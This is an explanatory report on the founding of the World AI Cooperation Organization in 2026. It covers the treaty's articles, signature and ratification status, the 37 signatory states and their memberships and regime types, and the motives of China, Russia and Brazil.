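# Who Founded the World AI Cooperation Organization: The 29 Signatories of July 2026 and the Absent Western States

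## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and what does its founding agreement commit states to?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body for cooperation on artificial intelligence, headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states signed its founding treaty, the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and a few more have signed since. Most of its planned work is helping countries obtain and use AI. WAICO is distinct from the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai where Chinese leaders have made their main announcements about the organisation.

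No member of the G7 or the European Union signed. The G7 is a forum of seven rich democracies: the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy. The European Union's 27 states share many laws, including a 2024 law on AI. Most signatories belong to the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific.

### From proposal to ceremony

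Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 in a speech at the opening of that year's WAIC. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) described the proposal as part of an effort to make AI development and governance more open and equitable. President Xi Jinping then promoted the plan abroad on 1 November 2025, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

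By 17 June 2026, officials in Beijing were telling reporters that they had sped up those preparations. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, the official reasons for creating the new body were to put multilateralism into practice and to answer a call from the Global South to close the gap between countries with digital technology and AI and those without.

The signing came ten days short of a year after Li's speech. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Some other governments sent deputy prime ministers, while Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement ...* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, which gave the event some UN endorsement, but WAICO is not a UN agency. The ministry described it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes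 of the UN Charter.

The next day, 17 July, Xi opened the 2026 WAIC and said that WAICO had come into being. The conference ran until 20 July and drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments therefore sent representatives but did not sign. In the state news agency Xinhua's report of the speech, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi put forward in 2023. The two principles that carry over most clearly are that each state decides for itself how to deploy AI and that AI should be a public good for all countries, with the UN as the framework.

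Xinhua's headline was premature, because on 17 July WAICO had 29 signatures but no ratifications, and a treaty organisation does not exist in law until its treaty enters into force. The gap between signature and entry into force matters for almost everything else about WAICO's present condition.

### Purposes and planned work

The fullest legal commentary comes from Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, who went through the main articles a month after the ceremony. Article 2 contains four purposes:

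- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way, so that everyone can have it;
- to widen international cooperation and build a fair, non-discriminatory environment for AI's development;
- to narrow the AI divide by making the technology and its services easier to get;
- to deal jointly with AI's risks, and to promote AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy.

These are broad enough that hardly any government would object to them. Article 3 is more specific. Unlike Article 2, it limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and military targeting systems. It also gives WAICO six functions. The first is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among members. The second is to support capacity building, which means training, technology, funding and advice that help a country develop and use AI itself. The third is to encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem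 (software and models that anyone may download and adapt). The fourth is to align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The fifth is to promote global governance in step with the UN's process, and the sixth is to work with other international organisations.

Magliveras is right that the functions partly repeat the purposes. The function of aligning rules and standards deserves the most attention because agreeing on a standard, unlike running a training course, may change a country's rules. A technical standard is a specification that products follow so that they work together or meet a common level of quality, and it gives a head start to companies whose designs already match it.

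Three work priorities emerged from this longer list after the July signings, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by a European project that follows standardisation in China. The first is capacity building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, to help developing countries gain equally from AI. The second is the matching platform, which is also supposed to advance "AI+" projects, China's label for bringing AI into existing industries and services. The platform would presumably introduce, for example, a ministry that wants software for reading X-rays to a firm or institute that can supply it. The third is support for the UN, including its Sustainable Development Goals and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

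Dealing with AI's risks is one of the four purposes in Article 2 of the agreement, but it has no work priority of its own. In November, China's foreign ministry likewise promised a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. WAICO's early plans are for a development agency more than a safety body, though it may still take up safety later under Article 2.

### Who may join, and who decides

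Under Article 10, membership is open to all states. Magliveras found no criteria or requirements in the article, so a state does not have to share certain political values to join. Applicants do need the approval of WAICO's Council, however, so "open to all" means that any state may apply. The Council may also grant observer status to any non-member state and to intergovernmental organisations, as SESEC noted.

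Under Article 5, the Council makes decisions and the Secretariat, the only other organ, carries them out. The Council can add subsidiary bodies and working groups as it sees fit. Its annual plenary session elects a Chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement does not specify the Chairperson's powers, but Magliveras expects the Council to define them in its rules of procedure, which it will have to write. He does not describe how the head of the Secretariat is chosen, although governments compete for that post in most international organisations.

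Under Article 7, a plenary session can take decisions only if at least two-thirds of all member states are present. They first try to reach consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. If consensus fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a draft passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. Each member's vote counts equally, regardless of its population or the size of its contribution, and Magliveras mentions no veto for the host country.

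His own sums need a correction. He calculated that 13 votes could carry a decision in a body of 29, and that in a body of three members a single vote would be enough. But 13 is less than two-thirds of the 20 members who make up the quorum, and one is less than two-thirds of two. If every member present casts a vote, the figures are these:

| Member states | Members needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
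|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras's lower numbers could be correct if WAICO's Council treats members that abstain as not voting, as the UN General Assembly does. In a meeting of two members, one could then abstain and the other could pass the decision alone. The Council has yet to write the rules of procedure that would settle this.

Magliveras's underlying concern is sound either way. With three members, any two make a quorum and can act in the name of the whole organisation, which he says would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement. The same rule could also work against China. In a Council of three, the other two members could outvote China, and in a Council of 38 with everybody present, 13 states could block anything China wanted. The agreement leaves states that depend on Chinese loans or technology formally free to do this,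 though they may not in practice.

### Money and the way out

Article 9 covers finance. Members pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council is to agree, starting from the classes that states already occupy in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union sorts its members into ten contribution classes, with an extra class for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also take account of a state's level of development and capacity to pay. Magliveras could not see why the drafters picked this model. One practical advantage might be that it avoids a long dispute over which class each state belongs in, as nearly every state already has a postal class. The agreement leaves the amounts to the Council and its financial regulations, so governments that signed in July did not know how much they would have to pay.

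Besides members' dues, WAICO may accept contributions from governments (Magliveras takes this to mean non-members), international organisations, corporations and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and the gift may not distort or restrict WAICO's purposes or functions. A technology company could therefore help fund WAICO, which works on technical standards, if the Council was satisfied that the gift would not have this effect. WAICO may also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras reads as permission to sell services to members and others.

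Under Article 17, a member can leave by giving written notice and naming a withdrawal date at least one year ahead. It must still meet obligations it has already taken on, such as unpaid contributions.

### Signature is not ratification

States usually become bound by a treaty in stages. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the common rules, and the four relevant terms have fairly exact meanings.

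When a treaty needs ratification, signing it settles the text and shows that a government intends to proceed toward ratification, but does not make the state a party. Signing also creates a modest duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose while the state decides whether to ratify.

Ratification is a signatory's consent to be bound by a treaty. Governments normally get approval at home first, often from a parliament, and then notify the other states or hand a document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's official record. Some states call ratification "acceptance" or "approval", with the same legal effect.

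Accession gets a state to the same place without a signature. It is the usual route for latecomers.

A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have consented to it. It normally sets its own condition for this, such as a certain number of ratifications. States that have only signed are not bound by the treaty until they ratify it.

For Russia, signing the agreement and becoming bound by it were separate steps. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026) reported that the Russian government had published an order on 17 July approving the signature of the agreement. The government needed a second decision to bind Russia to the agreement's terms, and took it four months later.

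The distinction also clears up confusion about the states that joined after the ceremony, including eight on 30 and 31 July. SESEC wrote that these eight "acceded", but Sputnik's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, described ministers and diplomats signing the agreement, most of them in the presence of a Chinese assistant foreign minister. Signature is more plausible, because a new member applying under Article 10 needs the Council's approval, and the Council did not yet exist in July.

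China's government counts later signatories as founding members along with the original 29. Its total had reached 38 by 9 November, one more than the number that signed at the ceremony and on the two days at the end of July, so states could evidently still join as founding members for a while after the ceremony. Magliveras mentions no deadline for doing so, and no privileges that would distinguish founding members from other members.

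### The legal position in December 2026

Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications, about a tenth of the number of states at the ceremony. That is very few for a world organization. The likely reason, according to Magliveras, is that a low threshold makes an early start almost certain.

China became the first state to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises the legislature's powers between its yearly full sessions, voted to do so. The decision, published in Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence with no conditions or reservations. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that being the first to ratify showed China's commitment to setting up the organisation, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua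 in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

Russia followed within two weeks. Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement for the government. The decree appeared on Russia's official legal portal the same day. It instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). That instruction suggests that China is the depositary. The Russian verb is "accept", not "ratify", but treaties commonly count the two equally toward entry into force, and there is no obvious reason to think this one is different.

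Two of the three required consents are known. Unless another state has finished the process with less publicity, the agreement was not yet in force at the start of December 2026, and WAICO did not yet exist as a legal person. That could change quickly, because only one more government has to complete its procedures, and several of the roughly three dozen candidates can probably do so by executive decision, as Russia did.

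On 9 November, Guo spoke of a preparatory process and of moving the organisation toward actual operation. According to Cao and Sun's report of the briefing, he did not name a head for the Secretariat, give a budget or set a date for a Council meeting. SESEC had written after the July signings that WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance. Some preparation can go ahead informally, and new organisations often have provisional staff before they legally exist. But the Council, which sets contributions and adopts the financial regulations, cannot do either until the agreement is in force.

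Despite the figure of 38 founding members, the low threshold means that WAICO will have only three members on the day of the third ratification, or a few more if other ratifications arrive at the same time. The remaining signatories will not have a vote. The first members could write the rules of procedure, set the scale of contributions, create working groups and begin approving applicants, all by a two-thirds vote among themselves. The articles that Magliveras describes do not require China to wait for more ratifications before it calls a first session, but it might well do so, since an organisation that claims to speak for the Global South would look foolish if its rules were written by China, Russia and one other state.

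He also sees a longer-term danger in the threshold of three ratifications. If other states are slow to ratify after the agreement takes effect, the few members must bear the costs, and some may consider invoking Article 17.

### What a signatory has promised

Signing the agreement without ratifying it commits a state to very little. The state owes no contributions and need not carry out the Council's decisions. It should not actively undermine the agreement, but that duty ends if it announces that it will not ratify.

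Ratification adds limited obligations. A member must pay an annual contribution, even if it was outvoted on the scale that sets the amount, and must give a year's notice before leaving. Most of the rest of what Magliveras describes is WAICO's mandate, which requires little of members themselves. For example, to "collectively address AI risks" is a purpose of the organisation, so it would be hard to accuse a member that did nothing about AI risks at home of breaking that clause.

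None of the articles Magliveras describes regulates an AI system or a company. They don't require safety tests, licences or accident reports, and they set no limits on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, puts direct duties on the firms that build and sell AI systems and backs them with fines. Magliveras points out that private companies do most of the world's AI development, yet his summary of the agreement mentions corporations only in Article 9, as possible donors.

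Rules could still come later. Magliveras imagines WAICO issuing principles and guidelines as "hard law", which would legally bind its members without a further treaty. This is possible, but he does not cite an article that gives the Council power to bind members on how they govern AI, and the function in Article 3 is to "align and coordinate" their rules. Governments usually treat such language as an invitation to negotiate. If the Council did claim a power to legislate, the dispute would be over whether Article 7, which allows decisions by two-thirds of those voting, also binds members that voted against them. A member that lost a vote could withdraw, but it would have to stay for at least another year.

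## Which states signed, and what do they have in common?

Of the 29 states that signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, twelve are in Asia, ten in Africa, four in Latin America and three in Europe. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July. The table follows the list in SESEC's briefing, except that it moves Russia from Asia to Europe, where UN statisticians place it.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 | Total |
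|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Oman | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
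| Europe | Russia, Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

Dominica, a Caribbean island state of roughly 70,000 people, signed on 30 July, and the other seven signed on 31 July. The much larger Dominican Republic is not on the list. Congo (Brazzaville) is the smaller of the two Congos.

In its account of the ceremony, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named only six of the 29 signatories: China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. This section therefore relies heavily on SESEC's list, which agrees with other accounts wherever the two can be compared. Uzbekistan and Ethiopia announced their own signatures. *Indonesia Joins 28 Other Nations to Launch Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026), from Indonesia's state radio, RRI, confirms that country's signature. Lesotho Tribune's *Lesotho joins WAICO as founding member* (2026) does the same for Lesotho. *Brazil and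 China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), a notice from Forum Macao, a body that links China with Portuguese-speaking countries, confirms Brazil's. Press reports add Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, so at least 14 of the 29 have a second source. The eight later signatories are better documented, because the Chinese ministry named each country and the person who signed for it.

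### Counts that do not match

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) listed Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus another 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* repeated the count and credited Reuters.

Those numbers add up to 28, one short of the 29 signatories, because the press list omits Nicaragua. The roster's 12 Asian signatories already include China, the host, but not Russia, so adding China separately would count it twice.

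The identity of the 38th founding member is also unclear. The total was still 37 at the end of July. By 3 November, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, was telling reporters that 38 countries had joined as founding members, according to Yicai's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026). Neither that official nor the foreign ministry's spokesman, in the November briefing that Cao and Sun reported, named the additional state.

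Singapore is one possibility. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 9 September that the country had received an invitation to WAICO and would consider it alongside its other dealings with China and its other AI partnerships. Singapore could have signed in the following eight weeks, but so could any other state that China had invited. The counts below therefore stop at 37.

### Who signed for each state

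Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to Shanghai. Kazakhstan's signer, Zhaslan Madiyev, is also its minister for artificial intelligence, and the other two are also foreign ministers. Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who coordinates economic policy. Uzbekistan chose its minister of digital technologies (Uzbekistan's Ministry of Justice, *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026), and Ethiopia chose its minister of innovation and technology, Belete Molla (Xinhua, *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership*, 2026).

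The signings at the end of July were more modest. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records that ministers from Brunei and Togo signed, both with portfolios that include digital affairs. Iran, Sudan, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed through their ambassadors to China. Hoang Van Tuan signed for Vietnam as chargé d'affaires ad interim, the diplomat who runs an embassy when the ambassador is away or the post is vacant.

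Under the law of treaties, a foreign minister can sign by virtue of the office, and anyone else normally needs a document from their government, known as full powers. Rank makes no further legal difference, so an authorized chargé's signature counts as much as a deputy prime minister's.

A signer's rank is also a poor guide to commitment. Russia's signer held a less senior post than several others at the ceremony, yet Russia became the second state to consent to be bound. The late signers may have used whoever was already in Beijing. The ministers' portfolios are probably more informative than their rank. Several governments chose signers who run digital policy at home, which fits an organisation that plans to offer training and technology.

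### Overlap with other organisations

Several signatories already belong to other groups together. The table compares the signatories with the membership lists of six bodies at the end of 2025. ASEAN (2026) still reported having 11 member states in May.

| Body | What it is | Of the 29 | Of the 37 | Signatories that belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS | A forum of large emerging economies, begun by Brazil, Russia, India and China | 6 | 7 | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa |
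| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) | A Eurasian security and economic group in which China and Russia are the leading powers | 8 | 9 | Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| ASEAN | The association of Southeast Asian states | 5 | 7 | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam |
| G20 | A forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union | 5 | 5 | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa |
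| OECD | A group of 38 mostly rich democracies that sets policy standards | 0 | 0 | None |
| GPAI | The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 around human rights and shared democratic values and now hosted by the OECD | 3 | 3 | Brazil, Senegal, Serbia |

The signatories overlap most with the SCO. All of its ten members except India signed. China has worked with most of these governments on security and trade for more than two decades, so they were the easiest to recruit. Eight of the 14 states that share a land border with China also signed.

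Seven of ASEAN's 11 members signed, but they did so individually, and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information told parliament that there is no ASEAN position on WAICO. Five of the seven signed at the ceremony, and Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

All five signatories from the G20 also belong to BRICS. In July 2025, three weeks before China proposed WAICO, BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro that placed much the same emphasis on development and sovereignty as WAICO does. But some BRICS members that backed the statement have not signed the WAICO agreement.

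None of the signatories is an OECD member, which is the clearest result in the table. But there is no sign that they see the OECD and the World AI Cooperation Organization as alternatives. Brazil and Indonesia were in formal talks to join the OECD when they signed in Shanghai.

It would be wrong to describe WAICO as BRICS or the SCO under another name. Only 13 of the 37 belong to either group. Adding ASEAN brings the number to 19, and adding GPAI makes it 21. The other 16 belong to none of the six bodies in their own right:

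- ten African states: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia;
- four from Latin America and the Caribbean: Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela;
- Oman and Georgia.

The African states on that list are represented in the G20 through the African Union, but few have had much say in the smaller groups where governments have written most of the international texts on AI.

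### Regime types

Most of the signatories are not democracies. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company in London, publishes a yearly Democracy Index that scores 167 states and territories from 0 to 10. Each score is the average of ratings for elections and pluralism, the working of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. The index sorts countries into full democracies (above 8), flawed democracies (above 6), hybrid regimes (above 4) and authoritarian regimes.

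In the index's 2024 edition, none of the 29 was a full democracy, and six were flawed democracies: South Africa, Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Serbia and Lesotho. Kenya, Senegal and Zambia were hybrid regimes, and the other 20 were authoritarian. Among the later signatories, Georgia and Tanzania were hybrid, while Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam were authoritarian. The index leaves out Brunei, an absolute monarchy, and Dominica, a parliamentary democracy. Counting Dominica, seven of the 37 signatories are democracies.

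A list with no OECD members on it was bound to look less democratic than the world as a whole. A fairer comparison is with the other states outside the OECD:

| Category in the 2024 index | All countries | Outside the OECD | Signatories | Share of those outside the OECD that signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or flawed democracy | 71 | 35 | 6 | 17% |
| Hybrid regime | 36 | 34 | 5 | 15% |
| Authoritarian regime | 60 | 60 | 24 | 40% |

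Even outside the OECD, authoritarian states were more than twice as likely to sign as democracies, so the absence of rich Western democracies cannot fully explain the pattern. This does not show that regime type was the reason, since authoritarian governments are also more common among both China's neighbours and its close diplomatic partners.

The labels are approximate. Senegal scored just below the threshold for a flawed democracy in a year when its opposition won the presidency. Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, moved Senegal up to "free" in its 2025 edition, and rated Indonesia, Malaysia and Serbia only "partly free". Tanzania's 2024 score predates the deadly violence around its October 2025 election. A different index or a later year would reclassify a few states, but would not make this mostly authoritarian list mostly democratic.

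### A study from before the signing

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) dated June 2026, made predictions about WAICO's membership before a roster existed. It compared the proposed body with 14 other international AI instruments and institutions. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, three of them in industrial engineering, and the fifth works at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They declare no competing interests. Tsinghua is a Chinese state university, so readers may want to discount some of the draft's warmer passages about WAICO, but the scores and data are public.

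The team picked prominent cases from four camps: Western and like-minded bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies of the Global South, and China's own initiatives. For each case they recorded how a state gets in. Some bodies screen states by shared values and some by capability, others take only states from one region, and the rest are open to all. (The results also label three cases simply as clubs, a category that the description of the method does not mention.) They then judged how strongly each founding text stresses certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of those marks into a single number:

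orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score means it leans towards rights and safety. WAICO and the BRICS statement both scored +2.0, and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative scored +1.5. GPAI scored −1.0, the Council of Europe's AI convention −1.5 and the European Union's AI Act −2.0. The UN's new dialogue and scientific panel on AI scored zero.

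The formula adds scores for three principles and subtracts scores for two, so totals can range from −2 to +3. A text that fully stressed all five would score +1, not zero. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics scored +1.0, so it could be perfectly even-handed. WAICO and GPAI fall on opposite sides of +1, and GPAI is further from it.

The team's main argument is that, before WAICO, no established international body was at once open to every state, free of conditions on values and focused first on development. The UN bodies are open but tie their work to human rights, while BRICS and the African Union share the development agenda but limit who can join. Only China's own 2023 initiative combined all three features, but it was a declaration rather than an organisation.

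An obvious objection is that Guey and colleagues find a gap only because they left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with nearly universal membership that has worked on the digital divide for decades. They reply that it is a technical agency, not a general forum for AI rules, and that it does not put sovereignty first. That is a fair answer, but it makes their claim quite narrow.

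The scoring needs some caution because it rests on the team's own judgement, and the team did not formally test whether different coders would agree. There was no treaty text in June, so they scored WAICO from China's proposal. The final agreement includes safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among its purposes, so someone scoring it now might mark it higher on safety and therefore lower overall.

Another of their scores is out of date. They gave WAICO one out of five for its institutional structure, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The agreement provides all of these on paper except a budget.

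### How the predictions fared

Guey and colleagues made three predictions and said their reading should change if the facts contradicted it. They gave no numbers, so the roster is only a loose test of the predictions.

They expected the members to be mainly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and this has held. The UN classifies 29 of the 37 as developing economies and the other eight, seven former Soviet republics and Serbia, as economies in transition. Eleven were on the UN's list of least developed countries when they signed. The members also include Brunei, Oman and Russia, which the World Bank's 2025 groupings put in the high-income class. The prediction was not bold, however, because reports about the regions of the invited states were already circulating when the team wrote, and the draft mentions them.

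They also expected no political or values-based condition for joining. The written rules set none, though the Council could still apply an unwritten political test when it votes on applicants. The hardest case would probably be one of the dozen or so states that have diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing. None of the 37 does. Most other countries don't either, so this is little evidence of how China chose its partners, but it does mean that no difficult case has yet shown whether membership is open in practice.

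The third prediction was that few states would belong to both WAICO and GPAI. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. GPAI had 44 member countries after it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. If 37 of the world's roughly 195 states had signed at random, about eight would have been GPAI members. Only three are, so the prediction holds.

It holds because the merger brought all 38 OECD members into GPAI, and none has signed the WAICO agreement. Only six of GPAI's 44 members were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Three of those six signed, and Singapore was still weighing its invitation in September, so GPAI membership did not stop non-OECD governments from signing. The split that Guey and colleagues describe looks more like a split between OECD members and everyone else than a choice between two sets of values.

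They also predicted that low overlap would reflect self-selection, because WAICO is open to everyone. The roster alone can't show whether this is right. Singapore's answer shows that China sent out invitations, so some absent states may not have been invited rather than having declined.

### Signatories in Western-led arrangements

Some WAICO signatories also take part in Western-led arrangements other than GPAI. Kenya was a founding member, and the only African member, of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024 so that government bodies could work together on testing advanced models. Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law when it opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Guey and colleagues say both arrangements screen members by their values,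 but Kenya and Georgia are hybrid regimes in the Democracy Index, so the screening cannot be very strict.

Looser commitments have drawn a wider range of states. China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on the risks of advanced AI from Britain's 2023 summit. The declaration created no organisation or duties, so endorsing it is weak evidence of belonging to any camp. But it does show that four of the 37 were willing to endorse a text about safety at a summit hosted by a Western government.

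Kazakhstan has gone furthest in joining both sides. On 26 June 2026 it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals and to reduce dependence on China. Twenty days later its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Neither signature bound Kazakhstan to much, because the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding and the WAICO agreement still needed ratification.

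At least six of the 37 have a formal place in a Western-led arrangement on AI or its supply chains: the three GPAI members, plus Kazakhstan, Kenya and Georgia. Four of the six (Brazil, Kenya, Senegal and Serbia) are democracies or hybrid regimes that signed at the July ceremony, do not belong to the SCO and have no land border with China.

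## Why did these governments sign?

Most of the governments that explained why they signed used the agreement's own language. Indonesia's minister spoke of healthy, beneficial, safe and equitable AI, Ethiopia's ministry of beneficial, safe and fair AI, and Brazil's foreign ministry of beneficial, safe and ethical AI. These aims are too broad to reveal much about motives. Officials' specific requests and their countries' existing deals with China and the West are better evidence.

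### What China offered

China announced several kinds of help around the time of the July conference. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) reports that China offered 5,000 training places over five years. It also reports plans for "AI application cooperation centres" in Southeast Asia, the Arab states, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and for wider access to Mazu, China's AI system for early warnings of dangerous weather. About six weeks later, Xi announced an AI cooperation centre and 100 projects for the states of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), according to *China anuncia centro de IA e 100 projetos de cooperação* (Brasil de Fato, 2026).

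The training offer is modest: 1,000 places a year, or about 28 for each of the 36 signatories other than China. If China spreads the places over all developing countries, each gets fewer than ten. That could make a difference to a small civil service like Lesotho's, but hardly to Brazil's or Pakistan's.

These offers also come from China, not WAICO, and a country apparently doesn't have to join WAICO to benefit. The regions that Starr lists include dozens of states that did not sign, and the SCO includes India, which has not signed. A government also didn't need to sign to do business in Shanghai. About 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the conference's governance meeting, and the Shanghai government estimated that intended purchases at the event totalled 20 billion yuan, or about $3 billion.

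The same is true of Chinese AI models. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models, so anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt them. Many poorer countries lack the computers, reliable electricity and engineers to do this. WAICO's planned matching platform might help them find suppliers, but the agreement does not promise to pay for what they need.

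Only members get a seat and an equal vote, and states don't have to pass a values test to join. Xinhua reported that UN Secretary-General Guterres told the conference that every nation "needs a seat at the table". The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, made a similar argument in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), hoping for rules that also take account of countries still building their digital capacity. TICON Africa, a technology industry group, was more interested in expertise and partnerships, according to ITEdgeNews. Its members could expect to win some of the resulting contracts.

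### Russia

Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that taking an active part in WAICO would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, according to *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian government's official newspaper, Российская газета. He also said that Russia wants transparent rules for "extraterritorial technologies", presumably meaning digital services that foreign companies run from outside a country's jurisdiction.

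Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Putin, was more combative. According to Sputnik, he told reporters that the United States does not share its AI technology because it is counting on dominance and on other countries' dependence, while Russian and Chinese models are open to all. This is an exaggeration, since American companies including Meta and OpenAI have published open-weight models, and some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed. But Russia has been cut off more than most countries. Western governments have restricted sales of advanced chips to it since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there.

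Neither man cited sanctions as a reason in these remarks, so the link is an inference. WAICO cannot lift export controls, but it gives Russia a place in an AI organisation from which no Western government can exclude it. Oreshkin also said the Russian and Chinese delegations had discussed closer cooperation between companies, which Russia could have pursued without a treaty.

Russia may export less AI than it hopes. Oreshkin claimed that Russia and China had made the most progress in AI of all the founding members. But the Global AI Index that Starr cites, from the British publisher Tortoise Media, ranks China second and Russia 29th, behind Malaysia (24th) and Brazil (25th).

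Accounts differ on who signed for Russia. China's foreign ministry named Oreshkin, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta named the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev. Both men were in Shanghai. If the newspaper is right, Russia sent a minister to sign, as several other governments did.

### Brazil

Brazil needed a new forum less than most signatories did. It has taken part in GPAI since 2020, as O Mundo Diplomático (2024) reported, and its Senate passed a risk-based AI bill in December 2024. The bill would give people rights against harmful automated decisions, which the WAICO agreement does not do.

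Brazil's foreign ministry described the new body as a supporter of safe, ethical and human-centred AI in its note on the signing, quoted in *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (Farinelli, 2026). Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira had given a clearer reason at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to O Mundo Diplomático, he called for an inclusive process with adequate representation of developing countries, and warned that leaving AI in the hands of a few could seriously harm democratic systems. WAICO meets the demand for representation, since developing countries have a large majority in it. It does less to address his concern about democracy, since most of its signatories are not democracies.

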